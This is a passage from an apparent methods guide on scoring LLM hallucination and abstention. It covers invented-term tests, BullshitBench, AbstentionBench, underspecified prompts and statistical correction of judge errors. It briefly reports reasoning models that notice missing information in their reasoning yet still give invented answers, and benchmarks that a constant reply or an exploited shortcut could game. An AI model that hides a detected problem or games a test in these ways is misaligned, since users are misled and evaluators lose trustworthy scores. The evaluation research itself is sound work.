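Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never claimed that invented terms existed when asked directly, but it explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. The wording of the question can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and anyone publishing a score should report the wording used. On invented names, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated at about the same rate, 29%, with both wordings.

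Labelling each response only as an abstention or not hides some errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false claims about related subjects. A response also counts as an abstention if it declines to give a date but treats the event as real, as in "No date is recorded for the Battle for Wagner". This leaves the user with the false belief that the battle took place.

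The test can also be too strict. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a reader can work out what the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. A model that gave that explanation would count as hallucinating. Someone who asks about the "Battle for Wagner" may well be thinking of the fighting at Fort Wagner in 1863, during the American Civil War. The best response would mention the real battle and point out the wrong name.

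Zero matches in Dolma don't prove that a term is unused. The collection ends in 2023, so it lacks newer terms, and it can also miss older ones. Jung and Gonen acknowledge both limits. They also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented terms, so these results apply to models answering without web search.

The opposite risk is treating a real term as meaningless. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, three chatbots invented answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?", but the abbreviation is real. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, which the *Nature* article includes in a diagram. It also stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes at once that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building pangenome graphs*. A model that said "PGGB doesn't exist" would be wrong, and a grader with only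 one of the two expansions on file would wrongly reject the other.

Denying that something exists is therefore a factual claim that should carry a penalty if it is false. The usual confidence threshold then applies. A model that is 60% sure a term is invented should deny that it exists at L = 1, but at L = 3 it should instead say "I don't recognise that term. Where did you see it?"

"I don't know" is a weak answer to a question about the largest prime but a good one to a question about an unfamiliar abbreviation. For an invented term, it seems fair to give full credit to a response that says the model doesn't recognise the term and that it may not exist. Requiring a flat denial would also train models to deny that real but obscure things exist.

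### Meaningless input

Sometimes a user sends only "..." or a row of smileys. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) include 60 unclear or nearly empty inputs in YapBench, a test of unnecessary length. For each input, they wrote the shortest adequate reply, such as "Could you clarify your question?" The score is the number of characters by which the model's reply exceeds this baseline, or 0 if it is no longer.

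GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest median on these inputs, at 18 extra characters. Grok 4.1 Fast had a median of 27 and GPT-5.2 had 190. Borisov and colleagues attribute the longer replies to a tendency to add unrequested help.

This measures length, not judgment. A model that replied "Paris" to a row of smileys would get a perfect score of 0, while one that asked for clarification in two friendly sentences would do worse. The 60 inputs also include "thanks", which needs only a short acknowledgment, and "fix this", which the model could act on if the user supplied the missing details. For input with no meaning, a judge could check whether the reply asks what the user wants without inventing a request, and the length score could then measure how concisely it does so. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that invite agreement with a falsehood, but the current version has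 none.

### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench's questions sound more like ones a professional would ask. According to its GitHub page, Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt, 2026) has 100 questions that combine real terms into something incoherent. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

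Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response on this scale.

| Verdict | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pushback | 2 | The response clearly rejects the broken premise |
| Partial challenge | 1 | The response notes a problem but still works with the premise |
| Accepted nonsense | 0 | The response treats the nonsense as valid |

The final score is the average of the three judges' grades. The next table shows the share of responses with clear pushback. The GPT-5.5 result comes from the project page's update of 7 May 2026, and the others come from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena.

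| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

GPT-5.5 chat clearly challenged the premise in 34 of 100 responses, partly challenged it in 39 and accepted the nonsense in 27. It therefore noticed a problem in 73% of the responses. A reader who sees only the 34% figure might think the model missed the nonsense about two times out of three.

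Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 published responses, argues that the benchmark confuses detecting nonsense with refusing to engage with it. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response 0. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs of detection in about 6% of the responses that scored 0.

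That is too few to overturn the ranking. The strict rule is also defensible, because a lawyer who receives a complete scoring system for "Fiduciary Intensity" may well use it despite the brief warning at the start. But under that rule the score measures what the response does for the user, so it shouldn't be labeled a detection rate, as it is in the benchmark's charts.

The same distinction affects one of the benchmark's best-known findings, Arena's report that extra reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting nonsense. Across 25 pairs of settings for the same model, Ashita Orbis found that more reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Ashita Orbis suggests that reasoning often makes responses longer, so the warning is harder to notice. That may be part of the explanation, but changes in length and score had a correlation of only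 −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did on average, despite a potential conflict of interest as both a judge and the benchmark's top scorer. GPT-5.2 showed more sign of favouritism, grading OpenAI's models about 0.26 points higher than the other judges' average on the two-point scale.

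### Why a test needs sound questions

Neither BullshitBench nor BSBench includes answerable control questions, so a program could get a perfect score on either by giving the same reply to every prompt. On BullshitBench, that reply could be "This question rests on a false premise", and the program would score higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. On BSBench, it could be a statement that the request is impossible.

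If a test includes sound questions as controls, an evaluator can calculate balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of nonsensical questions a model rejects and the share of sound questions it accepts. The table assumes 100 questions of each kind.

| Model's behaviour | Nonsense rejected | Sound questions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
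| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rejects 80 nonsensical and 5 sound questions | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

Averaging the two rates also keeps the score from being skewed when a test has unequal numbers of nonsensical and sound questions. If a test had 100 nonsensical questions and only 20 sound ones, a model that rejected everything would have a plain accuracy of 83%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 50%.

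A control counts as accepted if the model tries to answer it, even if the answer is wrong. Wrong answers belong in the ordinary factual score. Otherwise, a model that accepts a hard question and gets it wrong would seem to have mistaken the question for nonsense.

The controls should resemble the nonsensical questions as closely as possible, so that a model can't separate them by topic or style. Often one small change to a nonsensical question is enough to make a control.

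| Nonsensical question | Control |
|---|---|
| Draw a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. | Draw a triangle with sides of 4, 5 and 8. |
| What can travel from Earth to the Sun in 2 seconds? | What can travel from Earth to the Moon in 2 seconds? (Light can.) |
| Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for work on the photoelectric effect? |
| When was the Battle for Wagner? | When was the Battle of Fort Wagner? |

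For invented terms, the controls also need to be obscure. Jung and Gonen compared invented terms with common real terms (at least 500 appearances in Dolma) and rare real terms (no more than 15). Most models abstained far more on invented terms than on common ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, three of the models that abstained most on invented terms, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so general caution may explain some of their success.

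Rare terms are a harder test. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, abstention rates for invented terms correlated more strongly with those for rare terms (0.755) than with those for common terms (0.322). Jung and Gonen see this as an advantage, because researchers can use invented terms in place of rare ones to study how models behave at the edge of their knowledge. For scoring, it means that models may be abstaining because a term is unfamiliar rather than because it doesn't exist. Suppose a model abstains on 90% of invented terms, 2% of common ones and 60% of rare ones. Its balanced accuracy is 94% with common terms as controls but only 65% with rare ones. A test with only common controls would miss a model that treats rare but real terms, such as PGGB, as invented.

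Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit the setting where people will use the model. Suppose only 1 in 100 real questions is nonsensical. Out of 10,000 questions, the model that scored 87.5% in the table would correctly reject 80 of the 100 nonsensical ones and wrongly reject 495 of the rest, so about six out of seven rejections would be mistakes. Publishing the two rates separately lets readers do this calculation for their own users.

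### Jokes, stories and hypotheticals

Sometimes a model should go along with an untrue premise. Someone who asks for a press release from the tourist board of Atlantis doesn't need to hear that Atlantis is a myth. A hypothetical question can even have a single correct answer. If light travelled ten times faster, it would take about 50 seconds to reach Earth from the Sun, and a model would be wrong to refuse to say so because light has a fixed speed.

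BullshitBench's rubric doesn't suit playful questions. According to Ashita Orbis, it gives 0 to a response that treats nonsensical terms as a metaphor and then answers. That is sensible when a doctor asks about a treatment that doesn't exist, but it would also give 0 to a good answer to a playful question about the viscosity of a company's sales pipeline.

A better test for these cases, from the same rubric, is whether the user would "walk away still believing the nonsensical premise". A reader of the Atlantis press release wouldn't, but a doctor who received a dosing schedule for an invented drug might.

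An evaluator can include playful prompts as a separate group of controls, which a model passes by playing along. One way to write them is to change only the purpose of a nonsensical question. For example, a model should correct the premise of "Which dose of this invented drug should I give?" but go along with "Write a scene in which a quack prescribes this invented drug." A model that does both is responding to what the user wants, not just to the strange word.

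Some prompts could be either serious or playful. For example, a manager might ask for the viscosity of the sales pipeline. A short note that viscosity is only a metaphor here, followed by a useful answer about slow deals, covers both possibilities. The evaluator should either give that response full credit or add a sentence to the prompt to clarify the user's intention.

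## Scoring answers when the prompt lacks needed context

A dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and asks a chatbot how much to give. The question has a definite answer, but nobody can work it out without the dog's weight. An underspecified prompt like this becomes answerable once the user adds the missing fact, unlike a question about the largest prime, which has no answer.

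The dog's weight is a missing premise, a fact that the calculation needs. A prompt can also leave the user's intention unclear, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of someone who asks about phones and means landlines. That question has no missing premise, and each reading of it has a good answer.

The two cases need different scores because any definite answer is a guess when a premise is missing, but it may be exactly what the user wanted when the intention is hidden. In the second case, the evaluator can't tell from the prompt and the response whether it was.

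Three-way grading handles neither case well. It gives both "I don't know" and "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5 to get the dose in milligrams. How much does she weigh?" a score of 0, even though the second reply gives the owner everything she needs to work out the dose.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the largest collection of such prompts. It combines 17 existing datasets, selected from 82 reviewed, with three new ones built from standard mathematics and science tests. Its more than 35,000 prompts include web searches, medical exam questions and moral dilemmas. Some are answerable, so the benchmark can also detect when models abstain too often.

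The prompts cover six reasons to abstain. "Underspecified context" corresponds to a missing premise and "underspecified intent" to a hidden intention. The other four are false premises, questions with no known answer, subjective questions and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. An average over all six is a poor measure of how models handle missing context, so the separate results are more useful.

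Kirichenko and colleagues made the three new datasets from problems that give some facts and then ask a question, by deleting everything before the question. "Anna has 12 apples and gives 5 to Ben. How many does she have left?" would become "How many does she have left?" They kept the original problems as controls.

The judge, a small open model called Llama 3.1 8B, classifies whether each response abstains. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from two models. The definition of abstaining is broad and includes caveats, requests for clarification and answers to only part of the question. The main score is the share of unanswerable prompts on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues call this share recall, but it is unrelated to the recall of an essay.

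GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average scores. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Scores varied far more between datasets. They were nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer, but nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set with missing patient details.

Kirichenko and colleagues' main finding is that two reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before the final answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The study compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even on mathematics, where they were better at solving complete problems, and they often invented the missing facts.

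Because each pair shares a base model, the comparison is good evidence that this extra training caused the drop. A second test also supports this conclusion. As the limit on s1.1's reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of incomplete sums and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

All these models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was wider than in the non-reasoning versions of the same models.

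Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) describing when a model should not answer. The prompt made both kinds of model abstain more often without causing many more needless abstentions. Evaluators should therefore publish any system prompt they use with the score.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model may write "the weight isn't given" halfway through its reasoning and still give a dose in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally recognise that a problem was unsolvable without saying so in their answers.

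Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. A judge read the reasoning to see whether the model had detected missing information, and the final answer showed whether it abstained. Before any special training, the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions.

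They then trained two open models with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises. The first two columns below are their results. The last two are calculated by subtraction, assuming that a model abstained only when it had noticed the missing premise.

| Model after training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Noticed but answered | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
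| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 64.7% | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |

The two models had started at 21.1% and 18.6%, so training helped a lot. Gu and colleagues focus on cases where a model detected the gap and answered anyway, but in both rows more of the failures came from not detecting the gap at all. If the Qwen model had abstained every time it detected a gap, it would still have answered more than a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

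The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model decides the question is unanswerable, it must abstain. This raised the abstention rate to nearly 100% among cases where the model noticed that context was missing. That rate should be reported with the detection rate, because a model that noticed only one gap in ten would also score 100% if it abstained each time.

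Detection is also harder to judge than abstention. The developers of s1 trained it to write "Wait" and recheck its work, so its reasoning contains doubts even about complete problems. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more signs of uncertainty but also flagged more answerable questions. The score should therefore depend on the final answer, which is what the user acts on. When the developer makes the reasoning available, it is useful for finding out why a model failed.

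### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what information was missing, yet they reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Continuing to reason after identifying the gap gives a model more chances to answer anyway.

The researchers compared the models with people, recruiting 126 participants and analysing the 83 who passed an attention check. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and identified both kinds well above chance. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because the participants had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models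 had to raise the problem in their own words.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes continued reasoning after the model has decided whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer complete questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of prompts.

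Gu and colleagues also use length, but give it less weight. In their reward, length can add or subtract at most 0.1 of a point, and only after a failure. A model that should have abstained and didn't is penalized less if it was brief, while a model that got a complete question wrong is penalized less if it reasoned for longer. This seems sensible, because a flat penalty on length could hurt performance on hard but answerable questions.

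### Removing one fact at a time

Almost any reader would recognise that a maths word problem is incomplete if its whole story were deleted. Real prompts usually omit one detail among many, so removing a single fact and comparing the result with the original is a harder and more realistic test.

QuestBench does this for school mathematics by taking one variable out of each problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does it for 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language, 16 on average, with English translations. The solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences.

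To choose which example to delete, they calculate a Question Damage Score. For example j, the score is

D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j

For example, a small invented puzzle has two questions, one on translating "the cat sleeps" (*pavo tolu*) and the other on translating "the bird sleeps" (*runa tolu*).

| Example | Translation | Words found only here | Questions that need them |
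|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *mika tolu* | the dog sleeps | *tolu* | 2 |
| 2. *mika sen* | the dog runs | none | 0 |
| 3. *pavo sen* | the cat runs | *pavo* | 1 |
| 4. *runa sen* | the bird runs | *runa* | 1 |

Deleting example 1 makes both questions unanswerable because *tolu* appears nowhere else, but both can still be answered without example 2. The targeted version of a puzzle omits the example with the highest score, and a second version omits one at random.

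In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above 0. The other seven contain enough repetition that they can still be solved after any single deletion, so they can serve as controls. If a model abstains on one of them after a deletion, it may be reacting to the missing line rather than to missing evidence.

Majmudar and Filatova told three leading models to abstain if the information was insufficient. The models rarely did, and they often translated correctly even when the prompt lacked an example that the score marked as essential.

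Those correct answers make the result hard to interpret. The olympiad published these puzzles between 2010 and 2025, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. It may also know the language already, as with the puzzle about Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. Or the prompt may still contain the evidence, because the score treats each word as a unit. It counts *cats* as lost even if *cat* and *dogs* remain and a solver could reconstruct the form from them. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this and call the score an approximation.

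A correct answer to a puzzle with missing information isn't a hallucination, though it may break the instruction to abstain. An evaluator should record such answers separately from wrong ones. Using problems with newly invented names and numbers would remove most of the doubt about whether a model remembered the missing information, because it couldn't have seen those details in training.

Matched pairs also allow a stricter score, in which a model passes a pair only if it answers the complete version correctly and abstains on the damaged one. This score can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If a model answers 80% of the complete versions correctly and abstains on 60% of the damaged ones, it could have passed anywhere from 40% to 60% of the pairs, depending on how its failures overlap.

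### Checking whether the response names what is missing

A model can abstain for the wrong reason. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that states cos(arctan x) = x for a positive x and asks for x² + y. The equation determines x, but the problem gives no value for y. If a model says it can't answer because x is unknown, its explanation would send the user looking for the wrong value.

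For an unanswerable question, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if its explanation matches a reference, as checked by a small language model used as a verifier. A response that doesn't abstain gets neither reward.

Liang and colleagues use o4-mini as the judge and report separately how often a model abstains and how often it correctly names the missing information. For example, a model might abstain on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and correctly name the missing information in 48 of them.

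| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Abstained | 80% |
| Abstained and named what was missing | 48% |
| Named what was missing, as a share of abstentions | 60% |
| Average reward (48 × 1 + 32 × 0.3, divided by 100) | 0.58 |

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, with an average reward of 0.3. The second measure is the most useful single figure for a user who wants to fix the prompt.

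Liang and colleagues used this reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model. They report that it clearly improved on its base model and handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. This is encouraging, but the test questions came from the same kinds of source as some of the training questions, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote explanations for both. A single reference is also a weak standard when a question lacks two facts or a user could fix it in more than one way.

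The scoring also requires an abstention to include the words "I don't know" in a marked box, so a model that asked "What is y?" would get no credit. An evaluator who uses the two-part score should accept a question that asks for the missing context as an abstention.

The reward for *answerable* questions should stay in training. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", and Gu and colleagues use the same values. This is the reverse of an error penalty, because guessing costs nothing and abstaining costs a point. Suppose a model has no idea how to solve a problem and isn't sure whether the problem is complete. If u is the probability that something is missing, and the model can name it, abstaining has an expected reward of

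u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

An incorrect answer scores 0 either way, so abstaining raises the expected score only if u is above 50%. If the model can't name the missing fact, abstaining has an expected score of 0.3u − (1 − u), and u has to be above 77%. These values teach a model to separate incomplete problems from difficult ones, as intended, but if used to score hallucination, they would favour a model that makes up an answer to every hard question.

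### Averaging over what the user might have meant

For a hidden intention, the evaluator needs to know what the user meant. When that information isn't available, the fair score is an average over the possibilities. If P(c) is the probability of context c, and s(r, c) is the score that response r would get in that context, then

S(r) = Σ P(c) × s(r, c)

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a certain question about phones mean mobile phones and 30% mean landlines. The model knows the right answer for each. If it answers for mobile phones, its average score is 0.7 − 0.3L, which is 0.4 at L = 1 and −0.2 at L = 3.

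The model has two other good options. It can answer for both kinds of phone, which makes every user read something irrelevant, or ask which kind the user means, which makes every user write another message. The table uses invented penalties of 0.1 points for the extra reading and 0.2 for the extra message.

| Response | User means mobile | User means landline | Average at L = 1 | Average at L = 3 |
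|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for mobile phones | 1 | −L | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Answers for landlines | −L | 1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Answers for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Asks which one | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering for both readings scores highest at either penalty, but only because there are just two. If each additional answer lowers the score by 0.1, covering four readings lowers it by 0.3, and asking scores higher. A request such as "recommend a book" has too many readings to cover, so the model has to guess or ask.

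The average score for asking holds only if every user replies. If a quarter leave instead, and those conversations score 0, the average falls to 0.6, which is still higher than the average for guessing at both penalties.

The calculation also shows when a guess is good enough. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading and a the cost of asking. Guessing beats asking when p − (1 − p)L is greater than 1 − a, which simplifies to

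p > 1 − a/(1 + L)

With a = 0.2, the guess has to match the user's meaning more than 80% of the time at L = 0, 90% at L = 1, 95% at L = 3 and 98% at L = 9. These thresholds are higher than the usual L/(1 + L) because the alternative to guessing is asking a useful question instead of just saying "I don't know".

### How a fixed answer key rewards the guess

Most benchmarks have one reference answer per question. Whoever writes the answer for the phone question will probably think of mobile phones, as most users do, and the answer key will then include only that reading.

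With such a key, the model that answers for mobile phones would get all 100 points over 100 users, although 30 of them got an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Averaging over contexts would give it 40 points at L = 1 and −20 at L = 3. Asking which phone the user means counts as an abstention, which scores 0 with the key and 80 with the average. The key's score for the reply that covers both depends on whether the judge looks for the reference answer anywhere in the text or objects to the second answer.

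The fixed key therefore reverses the ranking, putting guessing above asking. Raising the error penalty doesn't help, because under this key the guess is never an error. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their theory with a "hidden context" that isn't in the prompt but could be used by a judge to identify errors. The average above is one way to do that.

Finding the probabilities is the difficult part. A company could estimate them from its users' follow-up messages. An outside evaluator would have to survey people or make an assumption, and should show how the score changes with that assumption. For example, if 90% of users meant mobile phones, the guess would score 0.8 at L = 1, the same as asking.

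### SemEval-2026 Task 8

SemEval-2026 Task 8, a recent competition, reported results separately for underspecified questions. In one track, each system got a conversation and reference passages and had to write the next reply. The test had 507 questions, of which 285 were answerable, 97 unanswerable, 78 underspecified and 47 partly answerable.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. Seven language models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini picked the one that the passages supported best. The table gives results for the whole system and for two of its models, which received either worked examples or a detailed set of instructions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

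| System | Answerable | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, judge picks the reply | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Seven models, random pick | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.6 with examples | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 with instructions | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with instructions | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Every version scored less than half as high on underspecified questions as on answerable ones. The winning system also did slightly worse on them than GLM-4.6 alone. Bondarenko and colleagues think the judge sometimes rated a confident reply higher than one that asked for clarification. The judge checked only whether the passages supported each claim, and an answer to the wrong reading of a question can easily pass.

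Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Each score is the harmonic mean of a reply's similarity to a reference reply, a judge's rating and the reply's support from the passages. Two good clarifying questions can share very few words, and a question may contain no claims for the passages to support. A reply that got 0.2 for similarity, 0.6 from the judge and 0.9 for support would have a harmonic mean of only 0.39. The figures also leave out the competition's adjustment for abstentions, so they don't show the share of questions that a system handled well. Counting the replies that asked a relevant question would be more informative.

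The most useful result for a developer is that the worked examples added 3.7 points for GLM-4.6 and 2.1 points for Llama on underspecified questions, compared with the instructions.

All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a system could get a perfect adjusted score on them by replying "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, and the winning system did so. Other test designers should avoid this flaw, because in real use a search nearly always returns something, and the model has to recognise when the results don't help.

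### Giving the evaluator the missing context

An evaluator can also avoid the guesswork by deciding what the user meant before grading. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya et al., 2024) proposes generating plausible details about the user and showing them to the person or model that compares the responses. In one of its examples, a user asks how antibiotics work against bacteria, and the best answer depends on how much the user already knows. Adding such details could change which of two models came out ahead.

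That result matters for interpreting leaderboards based on preferences. Without context, two judges may prefer different answers because one imagines a schoolchild asking and the other a medical student, so their disagreement is not evidence about the models.

The test measures how well a model's default answer suits different users when only the judge sees the context, and how well the model adapts when it sees the context too. Neither version gives the model a reason to ask a clarifying question. An evaluator could test whether it asks by hiding the context from the model, letting it ask questions in a short conversation, and averaging the scores across contexts.

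1. Write the plausible contexts for each prompt and estimate how common each one is.
2. Give the model the prompt without any context.
3. If the model asks a question, have a second model play the user and reply according to one of the contexts.
4. Grade the final answer against the reference for that context.
5. Subtract a fixed cost for each question the model asked.
6. Repeat for the other contexts and average the scores with the weights from step 1.

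In this version, a vague question scores lower than a good one without any extra rule. "Could you tell me more?" may not get the simulated user to say "landline", and then the model has lost points for asking and still has to guess. The simulated user must reveal only what the question asks for, or a vague question will work as well as a good one.

### The objection that users dislike needless questions

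A score that gave credit for every clarifying question would encourage chatbots to ask tiresome ones, such as which London the user means before giving the weather. Tsvilodub and colleagues accept this point, writing that models should abstain only in critical cases rather than refuse every underspecified request.

The penalty for asking already addresses part of the objection. If 98% of users mean London in England, a guess scores 0.96 at L = 1 and a question scores 0.8. But the penalty for asking works only if the test also includes controls, which here are clear prompts that need no question.

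Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real prompts are as ambiguous as the phone question and the other 950 are clear. A model that asks a question on 80% of the ambiguous prompts and 10% of the clear ones asks 40 useful questions and 95 needless ones. At L = 1, each useful question raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, which adds 16 points in total, but the needless ones lose 19, so the model would score higher if it never asked. At L = 3, each useful question adds a full point, for a net gain of 21. The objection is therefore strong for everyday requests but weak where a wrong answer does real harm.

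A model can often avoid the choice by stating its assumption, as in "Assuming you mean a mobile phone, ..." Most users then get their answer at once, and the rest can see that it doesn't apply to them. If those users lose 0.4 of a point because they have to correct the assumption, the average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, close to the 0.9 for answering both readings. AbstentionBench's broad definition could count such a reply as an abstention because of the caveat, while Abstain-R1's format would count it as an answer. An evaluator should give these replies their own label and check whether the assumption is visible and reasonable.

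Stating an assumption works less well when a premise is missing. "Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg" is correct arithmetic, but a hurried owner may remember only the 100 mg. Telling the owner to multiply the dog's weight by 5 is safer, because she can't get a dose without supplying the weight.

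## Correcting for judge errors and reporting the results

Claim checks, checklists, intelligibility checks and tests with unanswerable prompts all depend on a judge, whose mistakes affect the score. These mistakes matter most when falsehoods are rare. Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would make these decisions on 10,000 claims.

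| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| True claims | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| All claims | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 7.6% of the claims as false, about two and a half times the real rate. Only 36% of the flagged claims are actually false, because the 5% of true claims it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of false claims it correctly flags.

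An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the real rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of false claims that the judge flags (here 90%), and *specificity* is the share of true claims that it passes (95%). Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255/0.85, or 3%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. That paper treats a correct response as the positive result, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't identify which flags are wrong.

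### When the formula fails

When falsehoods are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the evaluator estimates specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 5.2% instead of 3%. An estimate of 93% gives 0.7%, and one of 92% gives an impossible negative rate.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. At J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten percentage points.

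Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. People label a random sample of the claims, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall score. For example, if the judge flags 15 of 200 sampled claims and people find 6 false claims among the same 200, the judge's rate is 4.5 points too high. Subtracting 4.5 points from the judge's overall rate of 7.6% gives about 3%.

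A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is smaller when the judge's verdicts track the human labels less closely. In this example, the best value is about 0.35.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI estimates vary less than the formula's in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if false claims are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. The formula avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI is therefore the better choice when the labelled sample is random, but its estimates could be biased if the sample is a collection of difficult cases labelled for another purpose. *Robust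 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies across outputs.

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. In the FActScore study, two people agreed on only 88% to 96% of labels, so if 3% of claims are false, human mistakes could easily outnumber the real falsehoods. A second person should check at least the claims that the first marks as false.

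### How many claims people need to check

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Even 30 is too few when falsehoods are rare, because if 3% of claims are false, there is a 40% chance that a random sample of 30 contains no false ones.

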